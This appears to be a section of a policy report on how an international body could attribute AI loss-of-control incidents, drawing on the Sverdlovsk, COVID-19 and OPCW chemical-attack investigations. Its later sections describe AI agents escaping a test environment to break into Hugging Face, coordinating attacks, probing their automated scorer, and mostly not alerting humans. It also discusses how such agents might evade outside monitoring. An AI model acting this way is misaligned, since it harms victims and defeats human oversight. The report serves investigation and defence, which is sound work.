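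Meselson and his colleagues reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. But *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which gave strong evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

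The team still had to find the source. It obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, checked the names against gravestones and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives, friends and survivors about where each patient had been. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, described how they then worked out the place and the day:

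- They had home and work addresses for 66 patients. Most had lived or worked in the south of the city, but nine had done neither.
- Five of those nine had attended classes for military reservists at an army base in the south. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening, so they had probably inhaled the spores in the daytime that week.
- When the team placed all 66 patients where they would probably have been in the daytime, 60 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long. It ran south from the military facility to the edge of the city.
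- Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
- Weather records from the city's airport showed that between the reservists' arrival and the first known illness, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April.

Experiments on monkeys showed that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks, which explained the late cases. The team concluded that the spores had escaped from the facility on 2 April. It estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram would have been enough to cause the outbreak.

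The evidence did not show what the facility was doing or what caused the release, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that both remained to be learned. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account may well be true, but Western inspectors had still not entered the facility when Frontline published the interview.

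The Soviet account was persuasive partly because much of it was true. Sheep had died, and officials had warned people about uninspected meat and confiscated it at highway checkpoints. A government that wanted to hide a loss of control of an AI system could similarly point to a real software update that went wrong on the same day. Investigators would then need evidence that only one of the two explanations would predict. In Sverdlovsk, the wind and the victims' locations provided that evidence.

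The team also relied on evidence that the KGB had missed or could not reach. The archived weather data came from a research centre in Colorado, and one family had a diary that confirmed when the reservists' classes began. For an AI incident, the closest equivalent would be traffic records held by telephone and cloud companies in other countries. Many companies delete such records within weeks or months, so investigators who had to wait 13 years, as Meselson's team did, would probably find nothing left. The investigating body should ask companies abroad on the first day to preserve their records, even if it has not yet decided whether to open a full inquiry.

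### The missing data on COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had less success investigating the origin of COVID-19. In 2021 its Director-General set up a group of 27 independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), to assess the evidence. The group met 52 times before reporting in June 2025. It had no raw data, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), and relied mostly on published scientific papers.

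WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic, more detail about animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about the work and safety conditions at laboratories there. WHO (2025) announced that China had shared none of it. WHO also asked to see laboratory audits and to interview staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre, but China refused. Representatives of the institute gave verbal assurances that it followed proper procedures, but the international team that went to China in 2021 did not inspect its laboratories. China proposed that WHO investigate laboratories in other countries instead.

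Other governments also withheld information. WHO asked for the data behind American government reports on the origin of the virus and did not get it. Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. The published American assessments conflicted. In 2021 four intelligence bodies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory-associated incident, with moderate confidence. Marietjie Venter, who chaired SAGO, called the information in intelligence reports "very speculative", according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*.

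SAGO concluded that most of the published evidence supported transmission from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not say when, where or how the virus first infected people. It could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident. It also lacked the evidence needed to confirm an animal origin, including investigations of the farms and traders that supplied the Wuhan markets. Twenty-three of the group's original members repeated in *COVID’s origins* (Nature, 2026) that there could be no certainty without more data.

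The politics also affected the group. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. One listed author recorded that she disagreed with evaluating a laboratory accident at all.

The main lesson for an AI investigator is to state what evidence is missing when one side of the question is better documented than the other. SAGO wrote of the weight of "available" evidence, and readers need that qualification because the group had much less evidence for assessing a laboratory accident. An investigator with thousands of log entries from a victim's network and none from the suspect laboratory would be in a similar position. It could say which explanation best fitted the victim's logs, but it should also name the records that could overturn that view and the party that holds them.

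In an AI case, government intelligence agencies may be the only outsiders who know what happened in a secret laboratory. SAGO's experience suggests that an international body should not give much weight to their conclusions without seeing the underlying data. Agencies are reluctant to reveal their sources, so the investigator may only be able to use their tips to find evidence it can check itself.

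### Looking for an uncontrolled AI system from outside

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is the best study so far of what outsiders could detect. It examines open-source intelligence, meaning the analysis of information that anyone can obtain without covert collection. It draws on interviews with 14 experts, in fields that included AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, and lists 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. It also rates how feasible and how valuable it would be to observe each trace. The table gives the ratings for six of the traces, along with a difficulty that an investigator of a state's laboratory would probably face.

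| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Likely difficulty in a dispute between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, posted by users, in which an AI system manipulates people or ignores instructions | High | High | A secret system has no public users |
| Far more work than the task required, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High | A spy agency could pick a trivial target as cover |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings that show an institution's use of AI drifting | High | Medium | Secretive governments publish few of them |
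| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High | A laboratory may run the model on its own computers |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of the system on new servers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High | The servers may be in several countries |
| Activity that never pauses or is too fast for a person | Medium | Low | People can easily imitate it with ordinary automation |

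Bollinger and colleagues have the most confidence in monitoring traffic to companies that run AI models. Many agents send each step of their work to a provider, which runs the model and returns the answer. The most capable models run at a small number of cloud providers, so an agent that depended on such a model would have to keep contacting one of them. The researchers suggest that outsiders could monitor this traffic without special access. Elsewhere they recognise that the cloud providers and model vendors are the ones who can see it, and they call for formal arrangements to share the data. The second position is more realistic. Anyone can look up who hosts a server, but traffic between two private parties is visible mainly to them and to the network operators in between.

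An international investigator would therefore need cloud providers to cooperate, and the providers' home governments could probably prevent that. The investigator would also need to act while the traffic still existed. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders can see less when agents run partly or wholly on local machines.

They caution that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and in June 2026 they had no confirmed incident on which to test their ideas. The intrusion at Hugging Face the following month provided an obvious test, whichever definition of loss of control is used. Judging by the public record, nobody seems to have identified the agents from open sources before OpenAI announced that they were its own. OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests, so their use of the model would presumably have looked like ordinary research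 from outside.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already uses one of these methods. Its Loss of Control Observatory collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly, and its researchers search them for credible cases of scheming, such as an AI system deceiving its user. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the researchers compiled more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

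These numbers are worth taking seriously as a warning, but they are hard to interpret. AI systems may be misbehaving more often, or more people may be using agents and posting about them. People also tend to post conversations because something odd happened, so the share of transcripts with incidents (about 1 in 260) is a poor guide to how often incidents happen in ordinary use. Many of the incidents would not count as a loss of control under the definition used here, because a user who catches a chatbot lying can usually end the conversation.

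The Observatory could still help an attribution body. If a government claimed that a widely used model had deceived its operators unprompted, investigators could check whether ordinary users had reported similar behavior from the same model. A long series of such reports would make the claim more believable, but it would not establish what had happened in that government's laboratory.

### How far outside evidence can go

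Outside evidence could probably show that something unusual was happening. In the hypothetical case of the payment networks, engineers in three countries could compare their logs and find the same agents. Satellites that measure heat might show whether a data centre was still running after officials claimed to have switched it off, but not what it was computing.

An outside investigation could often also show roughly where the trouble came from, but with less certainty than in Sverdlovsk. The spores there went where the wind carried them, whereas an AI agent can rent a server in one country and use it to attack another, so the victim's logs may point to the wrong place. Investigators would have to follow the trail from one hosting company to the next, and they might get no further if a single company refused to help or had deleted its records.

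Outside investigators would have much more trouble showing that no person was directing the agents. An order given inside the laboratory might leave no trace in a victim's network, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that no order was given. Bollinger and colleagues' study excludes cases in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. That is reasonable for designing a warning system, but an attribution body could not begin by ruling those cases out.

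Investigators outside the state can more easily prove that someone was directing the agents than that no one was. One authentic message naming the targets would be enough, as would corroborated testimony from a credible engineer who had seen the order. To show that no one was directing them, investigators would need a witness senior enough to have known about any order, and even that person might not have known about a separate intelligence operation. With no access, the body should normally report that it could not determine whether anyone was directing the agents.

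The timing of a shutdown may be a partial exception, because outsiders can sometimes observe it. Researchers who monitor internet routing can often see within minutes when a large network goes offline. But even if officials cut off their own laboratory before anyone abroad complained, they might still have ordered the attack and then panicked when it spread.

### What a refusal of access can prove

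Investigators will naturally wonder what a government is hiding when it keeps them out. How much a refusal should count depends on how often a government with nothing to hide would also refuse. Suppose that investigators begin by thinking it equally likely that a government is or is not concealing something about the incident. Suppose too that 95% of concealing governments would refuse entry, and that 70% of innocent ones would do the same to protect military and commercial secrets. After a refusal, the probability of concealment is:

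0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

The refusal has barely changed the investigators' view. But if they ask for something so limited that only 10% of innocent governments would refuse, the result is very different:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for how innocent governments behave. But the calculation shows why investigators should make some narrow requests as well as broad ones. A government has many innocent reasons to keep foreigners from moving freely around a military laboratory, but fewer to stop a neutral expert from checking one log file against its deposited hash. A rival that wants to make an innocent government look guilty will prefer a sweeping demand, so the investigator, not the accuser, should decide what to ask for.

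States often refuse investigators' requests. In the COVID-19 inquiry, China, the United States and Germany all failed to provide information that WHO wanted, and they can hardly all have been concealing the same thing. The Syrian government, which restricted nuclear inspectors, did have a reactor to hide, but the inspectors' case in 2011 would have been very weak if it had rested on the refusal.

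International judges have been cautious too. In 1949 the International Court of Justice decided a case about mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. It held that Albania's control of those waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. But because that control made it hard for Britain to get direct proof, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania lost, largely because it had watched the strait so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. Britain had also withheld some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from this beyond what the events already showed.

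The commission on North Korea also drew only limited conclusions from non-cooperation. It had repeatedly invited the government to attend hearings, question witnesses and correct the draft findings, and received no reply. The commissioners wrote that they could therefore draw inferences "more comfortably" from information that already met their standard, but they did not treat the silence as proof of any particular abuse. The invitations also left North Korea little basis for claiming later that it had not been given a chance to respond.

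In an AI case, a refusal would also do almost nothing to show what a government was hiding. Even if investigators were 90% sure that it was hiding something, that could be a loss of control, a covert attack or a security failure that had let a thief in. All three would give officials a strong motive to keep inspectors out. A refusal could still strengthen a finding that the government's public account was unreliable.

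## Building a case from remains, documents and witnesses

When the IIT began investigating Kafr Zeita in March 2024, the Syrian government would not let it into the country. That government fell halfway through the investigation, and by the time the team finished in December 2025, it had met officials in Syria and obtained some of the old government's records. The team's fifth report, published in January 2026, describes nearly every step of the investigation. According to the OPCW, the work involved more than 15,600 files (over 980 gigabytes), 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples.

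### Choosing the case and the explanations to test

When choosing which attacks to investigate, the IIT considers how severe each attack was, which chemical the attackers used, and how much apparently reliable information already exists. Kafr Zeita was not on its original list because the Fact-Finding Mission did not report on the attack until 2022. By then the evidence was fairly good. The mission had held its first interview, remotely, two days after the attack (OPCW, 2022), and the OPCW had been storing the cylinder since April 2017.

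The IIT makes sensible use of a small staff by picking well-documented cases, but its record of reaching findings is therefore a poor guide to how often attribution is possible. An AI investigator that had to take every emergency would probably fail more often.

When it planned the investigation, the team wrote down its competing explanations, including two kinds of staging. It also considered the Assad government's argument that using gas in an open valley would have been militarily futile. This argument was weak because fighters were using caves in the valley as command positions, and chlorine is about 2.5 times as dense as air, so it sinks into low places. There was also hardly any wind. The wind readings came from Latakia, on the coast, but witnesses at Kafr Zeita also remembered a calm evening.

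The IIT cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to cooperate with the OPCW, but in practice the team depends on what governments, organisations and individuals choose to give it. In June 2024 the team asked Syria for information and offered to meet officials wherever they liked, but Syria never replied. The team also approached other governments it thought might have relevant material.

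### What the witnesses could establish

The Fact-Finding Mission had taken 29 of the 53 statements. The IIT held its own interviews more than seven years after the attack, and some people struggled to remember details. Professional translators worked from full transcripts, which let the team check what the interpreters had said. The team did not pay organisations that put it in touch with witnesses, and it avoided contacting people when doing so seemed likely to endanger them. Only three of the statements came from women.

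Witnesses were most useful for establishing the time of the attack and the type of aircraft. Eighteen put the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, and the first social media alert appeared at 19:17. Twenty people who saw or heard the attack described a helicopter. Some had heard warnings from "spotters", who watched the sky and listened to pilots' radio traffic. At least 13 remembered a smell like chlorine cleaning products.

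At least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the IIT gives the time of sunset as 18:16, at least 44 minutes before the attack, and does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps people mixed up memories of different attacks, since aircraft were striking the area almost daily. The finding still holds because the alert at 19:17 makes a much earlier attack unlikely, but the team would have struggled to support it from witnesses' memories alone.

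Two toxicologists reviewed anonymised accounts from 28 people and concluded that the symptoms fitted chlorine or a similar irritant gas. The IIT acknowledged that such symptoms are not unique to chlorine. It counted at least 62 people with symptoms, none of whom died.

### How chemistry tested for staging

The best evidence was the cylinder, a yellow industrial gas container about 1.4 metres long with a bulging, ruptured head. The OPCW received it more than six months after the attack and could not confirm where it had been before then. A munitions specialist therefore compared it with photographs from the morning after the attack and concluded that it was the same object. The Fact-Finding Mission had already linked it to the attack through witnesses and metadata from digital images.

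Markings on the cylinder showed that a Chinese company had made it in 2001 to hold chlorine. The OPCW said in a March 2026 correction that it had listed the markings only as a description and that they did not indicate the cylinder's origin or contents. Evidence that the cylinder had contained chlorine therefore had to come from chemical analysis. In October 2024 the team took 12 new samples from the cylinder: six of rust, four of paint and two from the broken brass valve.

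The residue on the cylinder was evidence against the possibility that someone had brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley and treated it to look like a weapon. Gas escaping from a broken valve should leave the most residue near the valve, and the laboratories found this pattern. Rust on the cylinder's neck had about seven times as much chloride as rust on its body. The IIT also commissioned research to find a substance that forms when chlorine attacks this type of paint, and that substance was 21 times as concentrated near the neck as on the body.

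Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that the broken surface of the brass valve had turned red-brown. The metal had lost zinc, leaving a layer of nearly pure copper. In experiments, chlorine gas produced a similar colour within 30 minutes. Hydrochloric acid browned brass only slightly in a day, and bleach turned it black-green, so a forger who had splashed the valve with bleach would have got the wrong colour. Imitating the whole pattern would have taken skilled chemists using several chemicals, which the IIT rated "highly unlikely".

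A forger could instead have moved a cylinder from an earlier chlorine attack. In that case the chemical traces would have been genuine but old. The red-brown surface of the brass on the Kafr Zeita cylinder showed that it had released chlorine recently, because that colour soon disappears under a pale crust. A valve from a 2018 attack at Saraqib was red-brown in a photograph taken less than 12 hours afterwards, but had visibly changed when inspectors photographed it 14 days later. The IIT also knew of no other reported attack nearby from which the cylinder could have come, and it "confidently" ruled out reuse. This seems right, though the Saraqib comparison could not distinguish one day from several, or exclude a recent release that nobody had reported.

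Chemistry alone could not exclude a forger who carried a full cylinder into the valley and opened it there. The damage to the metal could. A ballistics expert calculated that the cylinder had struck rocky ground nose first at about 120 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from rest would have to fall this far to reach that speed:

height = speed² ÷ (2 × gravity) = 120² ÷ (2 × 9.8) ≈ 735 metres

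The valley's sides are only 20 to 30 metres high. The Fact-Finding Mission had found no traces of explosives, and the expert thought the same bulge would be extremely difficult to produce artificially. The IIT concluded that the cylinder had come from an aircraft.

It also cited the cylinder's design as evidence against staging. Metal fragments showed that the cylinder had been in a cradle with stabilising fins. This was the first known attack with that design, which was used again in later attacks that the IIT attributed to Syrian government forces. A forger in 2016 would presumably have copied a weapon the government was already known to use, and could not have known what it would use next. The argument is clever, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects the IIT's findings about the later attacks.

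### From the impact to the commanders

A trajectory expert then ran more than 40,000 simulations to find what kind of flight would produce such an impact. A slow helicopter above 800 metres or a fast one above 550 metres would fit. An aeroplane would fit only if it flew very low and unusually slowly, on a path that contradicted the witnesses. The cradle also looked too weak to hold the cylinder under a wing. The IIT concluded that a crew had pushed the cylinder out of the cargo bay of an Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport helicopter.

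To find where the helicopter had come from, the team examined 13 airbases within range. It ruled out six because opposition groups held them and had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line and too far from the target. Satellite pictures showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six. The team settled on Hama, the nearest of the four, because witnesses, including at least five spotters, pointed to it, and former pilots and military experts supported that conclusion.

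The evidence became thinner as the investigation moved from the cylinder to the people responsible, because the cylinder's rust and dents could not identify a pilot. Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria, and the IIT attributed this helicopter to the Syrian air force partly because it had no information that anyone else had operated it. That reason relies on an absence of evidence, although the pattern of earlier and later attacks supports the attribution. The team also had a recording said to be of the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but it could not authenticate the recording and left it out of its findings.

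The IIT also found that Syria's high command had given field commanders authority to use chlorine. The team had good reason to think someone had ordered this attack, but nine years later, and with a new government's help, it could not establish the chain of command for the order. An AI investigator trying to show that nobody gave an order would usually have a harder task.

### What access to Syria added

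This was the IIT's first investigation with full access to Syria. The new president promised cooperation in February 2025, and team members visited in June and September. On the second visit, officials gave them documents. But security and logistical problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita. Its experts had advised that the site was unlikely to yield much new evidence about the perpetrators after so many years and so much damage.

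Flight records from Hama for the day of the attack do not show an Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the IIT that Syria might have left a chemical mission out of its official records because it usually kept such missions secret. This is plausible, and the IIT deserves credit for publishing evidence that did not help its case. However, if a record of a matching take-off would have strengthened the finding, the lack of one should weaken the finding at least slightly, unless Syria never recorded these missions.

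The explanation could be tested against Hama's records for 25 March 2017. The IIT has found that a helicopter from Hama dropped chlorine on a hospital at Ltamenah that day. If the records also omit that flight, the gap at Kafr Zeita would look much less troubling.

Other documents supported the finding that the Tiger Forces controlled helicopters at Hama. Access seems to have added some detail about command without changing the main conclusion, which was based on a cylinder that had been in the OPCW's custody for years. Access would probably matter much more in an AI investigation, because the records inside the suspect laboratory might be the main evidence.

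### Protecting the evidence from error and tampering

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence from collection to analysis. The OPCW gives each sample a code and a numbered, tamper-proof seal. Its own laboratory divides the sample and sends parts to two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. The two laboratories check the seals and analyse the parts separately.

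The OPCW also sends control samples. A positive control contains a known chemical and a negative control does not, so a wrong result on either reveals a problem with the analysis. Leaked control results can confuse outsiders. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report from the Salisbury case and suggested that the poison was BZ, an incapacitating chemical. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample, as Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) recounts.

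For Kafr Zeita, the IIT hired nine outside experts and specialists from three regions, all new to the incident. This reduced the risk that people would defend their own earlier conclusions. But not every result was independent, because the trajectory expert started from the ballistics expert's estimate of the impact speed. An error in that estimate would have affected the conclusions about the aircraft.

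The IIT bases its findings on how well all the evidence fits together. Agreement is most valuable when the sources are unlikely to share a mistake. A photograph of the valve, the chemistry of the paint and the shape of the dent are very unlikely to all mislead investigators in the same way, whereas five spotters who passed information to one another could all repeat the same error.

### The dispute over Douma

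The OPCW's most damaging dispute over evidence began with its own staff. In March 2019, its Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Two former inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, challenged how the organisation had reached this conclusion.

Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found in residential buildings and concluded that someone had more probably placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would imply staging. His paper appeared online in May 2019. He later told a meeting at the UN that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place. According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the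 matter.

Whelan was the main author of an interim report in 2018. His chief complaint is that the final report omitted the opinion of German military toxicologists whom he and two colleagues had consulted. Whelan (2026) writes that the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He also says that the levels of certain chlorinated chemicals were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment, and objects that the final report left this out. He says that when he wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, he was challenging how the evidence was handled, not claiming that there had been no attack.

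The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence. According to its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had only a minor supporting role. He had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or three independent experts' assessments of the cylinders. Whelan left in August 2018, before most of the analysis, and had agreed in writing to the published interim report. Arias told member states that the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

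These are reasonable grounds for caution about the inspectors' conclusions, but they do not show that the conclusions were wrong. An engineer can interpret a dent correctly without having read the witness statements, and the date Whelan left has no bearing on whether the toxicologists were right.

The inquiry Arias ordered dealt with leaks. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, told member states that she had led it with the help of two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people, but Henderson and Whelan did not give evidence. Al-Bab, a website strongly critical of both men, says Whelan responded with questions and demands about the procedure. The OPCW concluded that both men had broken confidentiality rules. It said Henderson had given university professors a drive of highly protected material and misled them into thinking they were working for the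 organisation. Investigators could not show that either man had put Henderson's paper online.

The remedies were more confidentiality training and a review of the confidentiality rules and the code of conduct. These measures would not have helped the next inspector who thought a report was wrong.

The IIT gave the best answer to the scientific objections in January 2023. It reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, modelled the gas and carried out trial drops of cylinders. It also reassessed the earlier experts' work and considered whether the scene had been staged or the gas delivered another way. OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One released chlorine into a building in very high concentrations and killed 43 people whom the team could name.

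Although the IIT could not visit the sites, its case is considerably stronger than the case for staging, because it tested the rival explanations against much more evidence than Henderson had. The investigation could not show that the OPCW had treated its critics fairly, and people who distrusted the organisation had little reason to believe another OPCW team.

In late 2025 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies, ruled for Whelan. Almassian, a commentator sympathetic to him, reports that it set aside two disciplinary decisions because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. The tribunal awarded Whelan €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. Almassian and Al-Bab, who are on opposite sides of the argument, both acknowledge that the tribunal did not decide what had happened at Douma.

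Whelan also quotes an email that the OPCW submitted to the tribunal, in which Arias's chief of cabinet told two officials to "not engage with this person". Maté (2026), writing for The Grayzone, which also published Whelan's account, says that the OPCW has acknowledged withholding the toxicologists' assessment. If so, withholding it was a mistake even if the toxicologists were wrong, because readers could not see why the team had rejected their advice.

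### Giving dissent a place in the report

An AI attribution body should let any investigator file a written technical dissent before a report comes out. Someone who had not worked on the case would check it, and the body would publish a summary with the team's reply. The report would also describe the advice of every expert consulted, including advice the team had rejected. It could withhold names where people might be at risk.

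Dissenters would need to see the full evidence first. The OPCW's best argument against Henderson was that he had not read the independent assessments of the cylinders. If managers had shown him those assessments and asked him to revise his paper, he might have changed his mind, and if not, they would have had a better objection to answer. Staff who leave partway through, as Whelan did, could record their views at that point and later comment on the final draft under the same confidentiality rules.

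This would carry risks. A government could press one of its citizens on the staff to dissent, and an accused state would certainly quote any published disagreement. But the Syrian government used the Douma affair anyway, when the Syrian Mission to the OPCW (2020) sent the organisation formal questions in April 2020 about its inquiry into the leaks. A published dissent with a good reply would do less harm than a leaked one that looked suppressed. The WHO group on COVID-19 let one of its authors record a disagreement, and its report still appeared.

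A body would still need to punish serious leaks, since they can endanger witnesses. Disciplinary proceedings should be separate from the scientific argument, and staff should know exactly what they are accused of. Whelan won on procedure, and his supporters presented the ruling as vindicating his claims about Douma. AI investigators would probably disagree more than chemists do, because it is often harder to establish why an AI agent acted as it did than whether chlorine was present.

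### The same safeguards for digital evidence

Most of the OPCW's safeguards have a digital counterpart, though some of these would be weaker. The table lists proposed counterparts, which no international body yet applies to AI.

| Safeguard at Kafr Zeita | Digital counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and a custody record | A hash of every file at the moment of copying, and a signed list of everyone who handles it | The hash cannot reveal changes made before the copying |
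| Two designated laboratories | Identical copies for several laboratories that have passed a common test | If the source file is false, every laboratory gets the same false file |
| Positive and negative controls | Logs from test runs, some containing a hidden human instruction and some not | Realistic controls require knowledge of the suspect laboratory's systems |
| Experts new to the incident | Analysts who have never worked on the system or for its developer | Few outsiders may understand the system well enough |
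| Brass that changes colour with age | Times recorded by companies the suspect does not control | The holder of a file can change its time stamp |
| Damage that only a fast impact explains | Limits on what chips and network connections can do | These expose impossible records but not plausible false ones |

Investigators can copy a log perfectly, which is an advantage over chemical evidence, because chemists use up part of a sample each time they test it, and there was only one Kafr Zeita cylinder. Even the accused state and its rivals could each repeat the whole analysis of a log. But if they agreed, the log could still be false, because their agreement would show only that they had read it correctly.

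Alteration is the bigger problem. The cylinder spent six months outside the OPCW's custody, but experts could still match its damage to early photographs and find chemical traces of what had happened to it. A log held for six months by a party to the dispute might contain no sign that someone had removed a line. Investigators should therefore copy whole storage devices where they can, since these sometimes retain fragments of deleted files. A careful official could erase those fragments too, so the best protection is still a hash deposited before the dispute began.

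Investigators could catch some forgeries by checking logs against physical limits, though a competent forger would stay within those limits. If a log showed an agent sending a terabyte abroad in two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, it would be wrong, because the connection could carry only 150 gigabytes in that time.

The argument from the cylinder's fins may apply better to AI. Suppose a log contains an entry about an obscure server that agents rented, and a foreign company discovers the server three weeks later. If an outside body had received the log's hash before the discovery, nobody could have added the entry afterwards to match the discovery. Someone who already knew about the server could still have planted the entry, but investigators would have far fewer suspects.

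## Examining the AI system itself

Investigators who have obtained a laboratory's logs still have to work out why its AI agents acted as they did. The closest precedent is from August 2026, when outside researchers studied the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The researchers had far better conditions than an international body could expect in a dispute between states, because OpenAI had admitted responsibility and invited them in. Even so, they could not answer some of the questions that would matter most in such a dispute.

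### How the two companies made the connection

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had assigned to hacking exercises in a supposedly sealed test environment. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, neither company knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

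By OpenAI's account, the companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff were following up an alarm on their own network when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. The match was strong evidence because each company had gathered its records before it knew what the other had. An attribution body could ensure the same independence by asking victims to deposit their findings before seeing any of the suspect's logs.

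That day OpenAI's responders also reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding other systems. Containing the agents was urgent, and the responders preserved some files, but such repairs can destroy evidence. Investigators who arrive later can study only what the operator decided to copy. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since identified. If a company that was trying to find every copy could miss one, investigators should not accept a government's assurance that it has switched everything off.

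### Three people, six days and seven questions

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR reports that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

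The team agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the team read were from 7 July or later.

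The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. That scope was defensible for a study of how AI agents behave, but an attribution body could not accept it, because it cannot establish a loss of control without asking what the people in charge knew and whether they could have stopped the system.

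The evidence improved greatly from one visit to the next. On the first visit, OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. It added about 200 transcripts during the visit. Late on the last day, it handed over the full set of 1.2 million entries, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the researchers could not tell what they were missing.

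The researchers found a good way to measure how much the transcripts left out. On their second visit, they took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the team already had. In the final collection of about 1,300, the researchers could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. That result gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the messages came from agents missing from the collection. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, METR estimated that the collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

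International investigators could run the same test on a suspect state. They would pick 100 hostile actions at random from the victims' logs and check whether the laboratory's transcripts contained them. A laboratory that had withheld half its transcripts would almost certainly fail. But the test would not reveal whether the laboratory had left out an instruction from an official, because the victims' logs would contain no trace of it.

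### What the transcripts established

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Most of the rest, and perhaps all of them, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR traced the main message board to one agent that had received an impossible task and asked for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours.

Some agents began managing others. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with it. Most agents, however, joined the attack without needing an order. METR used its tools to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 sought information about the automated scorer that would grade them, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% took part in the attack.

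A few agents hesitated on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human or reporting the misconduct outside the group, but none did.

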